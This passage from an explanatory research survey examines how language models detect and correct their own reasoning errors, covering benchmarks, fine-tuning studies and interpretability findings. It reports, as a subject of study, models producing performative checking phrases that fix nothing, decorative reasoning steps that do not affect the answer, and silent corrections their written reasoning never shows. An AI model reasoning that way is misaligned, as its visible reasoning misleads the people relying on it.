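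*Self-Correction Bench* also conflicts less with Wu and colleagues' findings than it first appears to. Its 14 models had an average blind spot rate of 64.5% for errors in their own answers, but the benchmark had planted those errors. The large improvement after fine-tuning on correction traces therefore shows that models got better at handling planted errors, as Wu and colleagues' models also did.

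These comparisons can explain the different results, but only some rest on controlled tests. Ye and colleagues tested the share of errors, masking, LoRA, and the kind of error within their task. None of the three projects planted both premature steps and wrong calculations in the same model's training data, and none measured how correction of natural errors changes with the amount of training.

### Training on the model's own errors instead

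Wu and colleagues conclude that the errors in supervised training must essentially match the model's own, or the training must give the model much more information about how to try something different. They say this helps explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they didn't use it to train any of their models. They also didn't fine-tune the second copy on its sibling's natural errors, although they had collected such errors and could check every step automatically. That experiment would show whether the source of the errors was the problem.

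The researchers tried having language models write more realistic errors, but found the results hard to control. The models often wrote that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked implausible.

Other evidence on transfer is mixed. CriticGPT, which was trained on planted bugs, got better at finding natural ones, but those were another model's mistakes, and its training included reinforcement learning. In plain self-play on code, training on generated bugs barely improved a model's ability to fix its own errors. Both projects used finished programs, whereas Wu and colleagues' models had to catch an error partway through a solution.

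Several studies have since trained larger models to continue from natural errors. *Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did so with two reasoning models, of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model attempted 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times. The researchers cut each failed attempt in half, had the model continue from the midpoint five times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. They then trained the model on those continuations, with the first half of the failed attempt masked.

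Training on 6,000 such recoveries gave better results than training on 6,000 ordinary correct solutions. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. The larger model scored 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%.

These gains may not come from error correction. The cut is at the halfway point, so the first half may not contain an error yet. Recoveries also come only from problems that the model sometimes fails, whereas correct solutions come from easy problems too, so the model may have benefited from harder problems. And the results vary so much between training sets that differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be noise. With 8,000 recoveries from the first round of data collection, the smaller model scored 40.0% on the same competition, but with 10,000 it scored 33.3%.

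*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* reports a small but more direct trial, in which practice on corrections of a model's own errors didn't reliably improve recovery. When these corrections replaced all of the usual training, average accuracy on five mathematics competitions fell by 7.25 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.42 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Using the model's own errors is evidently not enough, even though the teacher that wrote the corrections could see the right solution.

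The same study shows that a model can recover from an error without labelling it as wrong. In their thinking mode, models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters recovered from 48.5%, 66.0% and 63.0% of their own verified errors. When given the correct solution, they recovered from between 74.5% and 88.5% of them. But in a separate test, also with the solution provided, they labelled only 13.0% to 25.5% of faulty passages as wrong. Some of those failures were answers that the grading program couldn't read. The models may often have solved the problem again without finding the mistake.

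*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* changed what the training rewards, using preference pairs that teach the model to favour a correction over continuing from the error. It applied the same 8,416 examples to seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so most of the errors can't have been the trained model's own. This raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.3 points over an earlier stage of training that taught the models only to prefer correct steps. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of the errors raised the average across the seven models by only about 0.3 points more.

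### When a stronger model takes over

The clearest gains from training on natural errors come when a stronger model shows how to recover from them. This approach is based on DAgger, a method from robotics in which the learner acts and an expert shows what the learner should have done in each situation it reached. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, adapted DAgger to models that fix bugs in software projects.

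A student model starts work on a bug, and an expert model takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one example, the student searches for 29 turns without finding the bug, and the expert then finds and fixes it. The researchers keep the attempt only if the final code passes all the tests. They mask the student's turns in training, so the student learns only how to continue from situations it gets itself into.

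Lauffer and colleagues report that, compared with training on the expert's complete attempts, this raised the share of SWE-bench Verified problems solved by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The larger student solved 40.0%, compared with 36.4% for an existing model trained on a similar number of expert attempts. However, that model's developers had measured 40.2%, so the size of the lead depends on the evaluation setup.

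Training the student model on its own complete attempts sometimes made it worse, even when the attempts had succeeded. Many contained long repetitive stretches, such as reading the same file piece by piece, and the model learned to repeat itself. Its own attempts helped most when another source supplied the continuation.

Natural errors also go out of date, as Kumar and colleagues found when their model's mistakes changed during training. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) argues that most correction data for models that use outside tools has the same problem, and generates errors during training instead.

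Beresnev and colleagues ran the experiment most comparable to Wu and colleagues' Sudoku experiment, using puzzles of the same 4×4 size. Adding the model's own failed attempts to its training gained 17 points, compared with about 10 points at best from planted errors in Wu and colleagues' experiment. But Beresnev and colleagues' model was also about three times as large, and it didn't have to continue with its mistakes still in its context. None of these larger studies trained the same model on planted errors for comparison, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the source of the errors.

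## Real checking or only the words of checking

Wu and colleagues found that some models trained on planted errors learned to write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeated the same wrong number. Such phrases are easy to learn because they are short and nearly identical in every correction trace, while fixing an error takes some command of the subject. A model can therefore learn the words of checking without the skill, so "wait" in a chain of thought doesn't show that the model has found an error.

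### What would count as checking

The clearest evidence of real checking is that flagging a step helps the model fix it, so that it gets the step right more often than it would by just writing the step again.

A recognition rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a model that wrote "wait" after every step would recognise every error.

A real check should also work on kinds of error that were not in the training data. A model that has practised only on planted carry errors may have learned only to recognise them.

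Finally, the model's internal states should differ between right and wrong steps, and that difference should affect what the model writes next. The difference alone is not enough. Ye and colleagues' probe of models' internal states was right 99% of the time, yet those models still made mistakes. Few experiments test for more than one or two of these signs.

### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench*, published by independent researcher Ken Tsui in July 2025 and revised in 2026, tests whether a model treats an error differently when the error appears to be its own. Tsui put the same wrong solution either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then let the model continue. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same sentence was in its own answer, it stopped there without correcting the error.

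If $A_{\text{own}}$ is the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer after an error in its own text, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is the share when the user appears to have made the error, then

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}.$$

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors in users' messages and 1.9% of the same errors in its own answers. Its blind spot is therefore

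$$1 - \frac{0.019}{0.652} \approx 0.971.$$

A value of 0 would mean the placement made no difference. Across 14 open models that answer without a long chain of thought, the average was 64.5%. Tsui also tested two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%).

The benchmark has three sets of problems. The first consists of trivial questions with obviously wrong answers. In the second, GPT-4.1 planted errors in school maths solutions. The third uses errors that language models made unprompted in harder maths, though these were other models' errors. The table gives the average share of right final answers for the 14 models:

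| Problems | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's answer | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The last column shows the simplest remedy, which requires no training. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models were evidently able to fix many of these errors but did not do so without an added word.

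Some of the gap may arise because the most likely token after a finished answer is the one that ends the text, whereas a user's message is normally followed by a reply. Adding "Wait" after the answer makes the model unlikely to stop there, whether or not it has detected an error.

### What "Wait" does to correct answers

Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so Tsui added "Wait" only where something was wrong. The word may have worked as a hint that there was an error. The benchmark can't measure how often the same word would make a model abandon a correct answer.

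d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tried a similar prompt on right and wrong answers alike. They had a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answer 500 maths problems many times over, then asked again with the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider" and an instruction to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong.

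About 217,000 of the first answers were wrong and 103,000 were right. The second pass fixed 23% of the wrong answers and spoiled 23% of the right ones. This produced a net gain because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started out right more than about half the time would have lost accuracy.

Some of these changes are not due to the prompt, because the model usually picked its tokens with some randomness and would have given some different answers anyway. The gains were larger for answers the model had been less certain of while writing them, which suggests using the prompt mainly for those answers.

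### Training on corrections, with and without success

Tsui traces the blind spot to the fine-tuning data. In five common datasets for non-reasoning models, the median example contains none of the words that usually introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 traces from one of those two sets. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, but the blind spot on the benchmark fell by 76.0%. On the school maths problems, the model recovered from 36.3% of the errors in its own answers, up from 1.9%. This is some evidence that the training transfers to new kinds of error. It is also evidence that the model fixes errors, since only correct final answers count towards the score.

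The 76.0% figure slightly overstates the result. On two of the three problem sets, the fine-tuned model got worse at correcting errors in users' messages, and a lower $A_{\text{user}}$ alone makes the blind spot smaller. On school maths, $A_{\text{user}}$ fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which gives a blind spot of 35%. If $A_{\text{user}}$ had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would have been 44%.

A second experiment used the same model and the same form of training, but the result was much less encouraging. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (February 2026) is about activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to push its text towards some topic. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards the topic of human body positions. The model wrote about standing and sitting, broke off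 with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then explained probability.

The 70-billion-parameter model restarted like this in 7.4% of its answers. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in at most 1.2%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on examples of such recoveries made it restart more often but no more successfully, even when the examples made up 90% of its training data. The larger model also restarted more often, in 31.7% of its answers, when prompted to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. About half of these restarts helped, as they had without the instruction.

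After training, the model tried to correct itself more often but succeeded at the same rate, as one would expect if it had learned only the words of checking. But the experiment may have been unable to show a higher success rate, which the researchers describe as a possible floor effect. The steering continued while the model tried to recover, so it could have kept the quality of all second attempts low, however good the model had become at correcting itself.

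In another part of the same study, the researchers gave the larger model off-topic openings from steered answers, with the steering switched off. The model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. About 95% of those restarts succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering, so that drag alone roughly halved the success rate. The untrained smaller model restarted too rarely to give a firm baseline, with at most about 54 restarts in 4,512 answers.

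Tsui's result shows that fine-tuning the same model can improve repair when nothing interferes with the second attempt. The studies also used different training texts: Tsui used reasoning traces on many subjects, while the steering study used short scripted recoveries. Nobody has trained a model on each and compared the results.

### The models' own errors, shown as somebody else's

Tsui also looked for the cause of the blind spot inside two models. Tsui recorded the internal activity at the last token of each error, both when the error was in the user's message and when it was in the model's answer, and averaged the difference between the two. Subtracting this average difference while Llama-3.1-8B processed an error in its own answer raised its success rate on school maths from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 1.9%. The difference carried over to other problems,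 so it seems to represent whether text is in the user's message or the model's answer, rather than the particular mistake.

Adding "Wait" hardly moved the models' activity in this direction, although it improved their answers more. At least two separate mechanisms can therefore trigger a correction. The experiment can't separate authorship from position, because moving a text into the user's message also moves it to an earlier turn.

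All of this concerns errors that someone else wrote. Tsui then collected errors that three models had made and failed to correct in their own answers to maths and factual questions, and presented them as a user's errors. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

That result limits what can be concluded from the 64.5%. If a model's main problem were reluctance to question its own text, it should have corrected many of these errors once they appeared to come from someone else, but at least 89% went uncorrected. The models may not have known the right answer or may have been unable to see what was wrong, and the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Some of the maths problems were also olympiad-level, but excluding them raised the correction rate on the remaining maths problems to only 10.5–12.5%.

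So adding "Wait" and changing the speaker both seem to bring out a real ability to correct errors that are easy for the model. Most errors that reach users are probably harder, since the model has just failed to avoid them.

### Finding the error or fixing it

Researchers disagree about whether detecting errors or repairing them limits models more. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that asking them to review an answer often made it worse. Tyen and colleagues suggested a reason that same year. In their tests, models could fix errors when they knew the location but could not find the errors themselves. Based on these two results, many later papers treat detection as the bottleneck.

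Daniel Theron's *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* supports the same view with newer evidence. Four open models solved maths problems and stated after each step how confident they were in the work so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the correct solutions, located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed attempts. At that step, the models' average confidence was between 95.1% and 99.9%.

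Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors, compared with 4.1% of similar correct steps. In the other three models, it fell that far at no more than 1.6% of errors. Theron also calculated AUROC, which here measures how often a randomly chosen correct step got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one at the same point in a solution. The models scored between 0.500 and 0.561, where 0.5 is chance.

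Theron then changed the confidence stated at the incorrect step. Models reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often with a stated confidence of 10% than with 95%, so they could use doubt that someone else supplied. But a stated confidence of 10% after a correct step lowered the share of right answers by up to 22.8 points. If doubt helped by 22.5 points and harmed by 22.8, a monitor would have to be right about half the time before its warnings did any good.

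Theron concludes that detection is the bottleneck, but models recovered from at most 38.5% of errors even when the errors were marked, so they may also have trouble with repair. Theron used only problems that each model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, so the models were capable of finding the right answers.

Whether a model looks worse at detecting errors or at correcting them probably depends on where the errors come from. A model's own errors tend to occur at steps that are hard for it, so a warning helps less with them than with planted errors. Experiments with planted errors will therefore tend to show a weakness in detection, while experiments with the model's own errors will tend to show weaknesses in both detection and correction.

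The way a model writes its reasoning also affects detection. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write separate thoughts instead of one continuous text, then name the first wrong thought and start again from the one before it. This improved accuracy by 20% to 40% over ordinary chains of thought when an outside checker reported whether the answer was right, and still produced a net gain without the checker. The method removes the wrong thought from the context, so the model doesn't have to write a correction with the mistake still there.

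### How a small model checks a sum

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model as it computes, have found one reason why models can miss errors in sums they can do. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) had four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge short solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The solutions came in pairs, and a model got a pair right only if it called the flawed solution invalid and the correct version valid, so calling everything wrong would have scored zero.

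The models got between about 60% and 99% of these pairs right. Then Bertolazzi and colleagues repeated the mistake in the conclusion, so the text read "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B now got only 12% right, and the other three also had great difficulty, even though all four could work out 5 + 8 without mistakes.

The order of the computation explains this. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, whose attention heads draw on earlier parts of the text. In the middle layers, the researchers found "consistency heads", which respond when the digits of two numbers match and largely determine whether the model calls a solution valid. The model accepts the solution because 16 matches 16, and the correct sum becomes available only in later layers, after that comparison.

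To test this account, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the internal activity from a late layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum was present, and added it to the first layer. This raised accuracy on the repeated mistakes by about 81 percentage points. The model already had the information needed for a real check, but in too late a layer for the check to use it.

A model's own errors usually seem harder for it to catch. A model that has written 16 by mistake will keep using 16, so its later text agrees with the mistake and passes a check for agreement. The finding also fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that models compute a step and check it in separate ways. However, the finding comes from very small models that had to judge immediately. A model that first writes the sum out again can read the new result from its own text before judging.

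Some tasks can be checked with just a comparison. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) studied a model trained to reach a target number given in the question. Disabling as few as three attention heads stopped it from verifying its solutions. Similar components were present before reinforcement learning, which may therefore have strengthened an existing way of checking instead of creating one.

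Other internal signals are related to correctness more generally. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states contain information about whether an answer is correct, even partway through a solution, but that the models use it poorly. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) measured how widely each attention head spreads its attention over the text. Wider attention was associated with wrong answers, and the measure distinguished correct from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.74, without any training.

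That is well above the 0.500 to 0.561 that Theron found for stated confidence, though the comparison is loose because one result is for whole answers and the other is for single steps. The gap suggests that models' internal activity can carry more information about their errors than their words do. Training on correction traces might teach a model to use such a signal, or only to write "wait" at plausible moments. Measuring the signal and the model's corrections together, before and after training, would help show which it learned.

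### Reflection that changes nothing

Reasoning models write a lot of text that reads like checking. Kang and colleagues found that most of it comes after a first answer and confirms that answer. To test what another model learns from such text, they cut correct chains of thought after the first, second, and so on up to the sixth candidate answer, then fine-tuned two models on each version with the same total number of tokens.

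Averaged over both models, training on the longest version gave an accuracy 4.05 percentage points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and corrections made during reflection for 0.3, although the models trained on the longest version wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per solution. They had learned to solve problems better, but had hardly learned to correct wrong answers. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflection in the training data showed the models more ways to solve each problem.

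Reasoning models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, though useful checking would follow the opposite pattern. Their reflection still had some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B early on most problems, it used 24.5% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 81.8%, which means nearly a fifth more wrong answers.

Changes of direction before the final answer don't look much better. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched over a million solutions by Qwen and Llama models for places where the model switched approaches, usually after a word such as "wait". They found switches in 6.31% of solutions. On maths problems, 28% of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions with a switch were correct, compared with 66% of those without. Further reinforcement learning didn't make the switches more frequent or more useful.

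Models may change course mainly when an attempt is already going wrong, so those two percentages don't show that shifts do harm. Comparing attempts at the same problem partly corrects for this, and a gap of about 8 points remained for the smallest model. But even on the same problem, an attempt that has gone wrong is more likely to contain a shift than one that has gone well. The prompted second pass is a better test of whether reconsidering helps, and its result depended on how often the model was right initially.

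A more direct test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in one step of a chain of thought and had the model answer at once. They did this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too. If $N$ and $S$ are the resulting changes in the probability of the model's original answer, the step's score is

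$$T = \frac{1}{2}\left(|N| + |S|\right).$$

A step counts as decorative if its score is at most 0.005, which means changing it moves the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On competition maths, more than 30% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those by Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

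A low $N$ does not show that a check is fake, because the earlier steps may already settle the answer, and a check that agrees with them then has nothing to change. $S$ is more informative, because a correct check that follows corrupted steps should lead the model back to the right answer. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the model followed such a check and recovered. In another, it ignored a correct check and gave the wrong answer. They could also change a model's internal activity to make it use checks it had been ignoring.

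### Repairs without any words

Models sometimes correct an error without writing anything about it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning of four models. In one case, a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning carried the error through to a result of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

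Silent correction was common in the three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. On school maths problems, 55% to 78% of their attempts had wrong reasoning and a right answer, while they corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases. Counting phrases like "wait" would have missed most of the R1 models' repairs, and such a count can also include empty reflection.

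The models might have ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again while writing the answer. Phan and colleagues hid the question so that the model had only the corrupted reasoning, and silent repairs still occurred. They also compared the models' internal activity when answering after corrupted reasoning and after sound reasoning. Adding the average difference to a model's activity made it better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made it worse.

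Silent repair nearly disappeared when the errors were the models' own. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong result in its reasoning on 17.5% of the ordinary school maths problems. It still gave the right answer in about 11% of those cases, or 1.9% of all the problems. The other three models repaired between 5% and 9% of their own errors.
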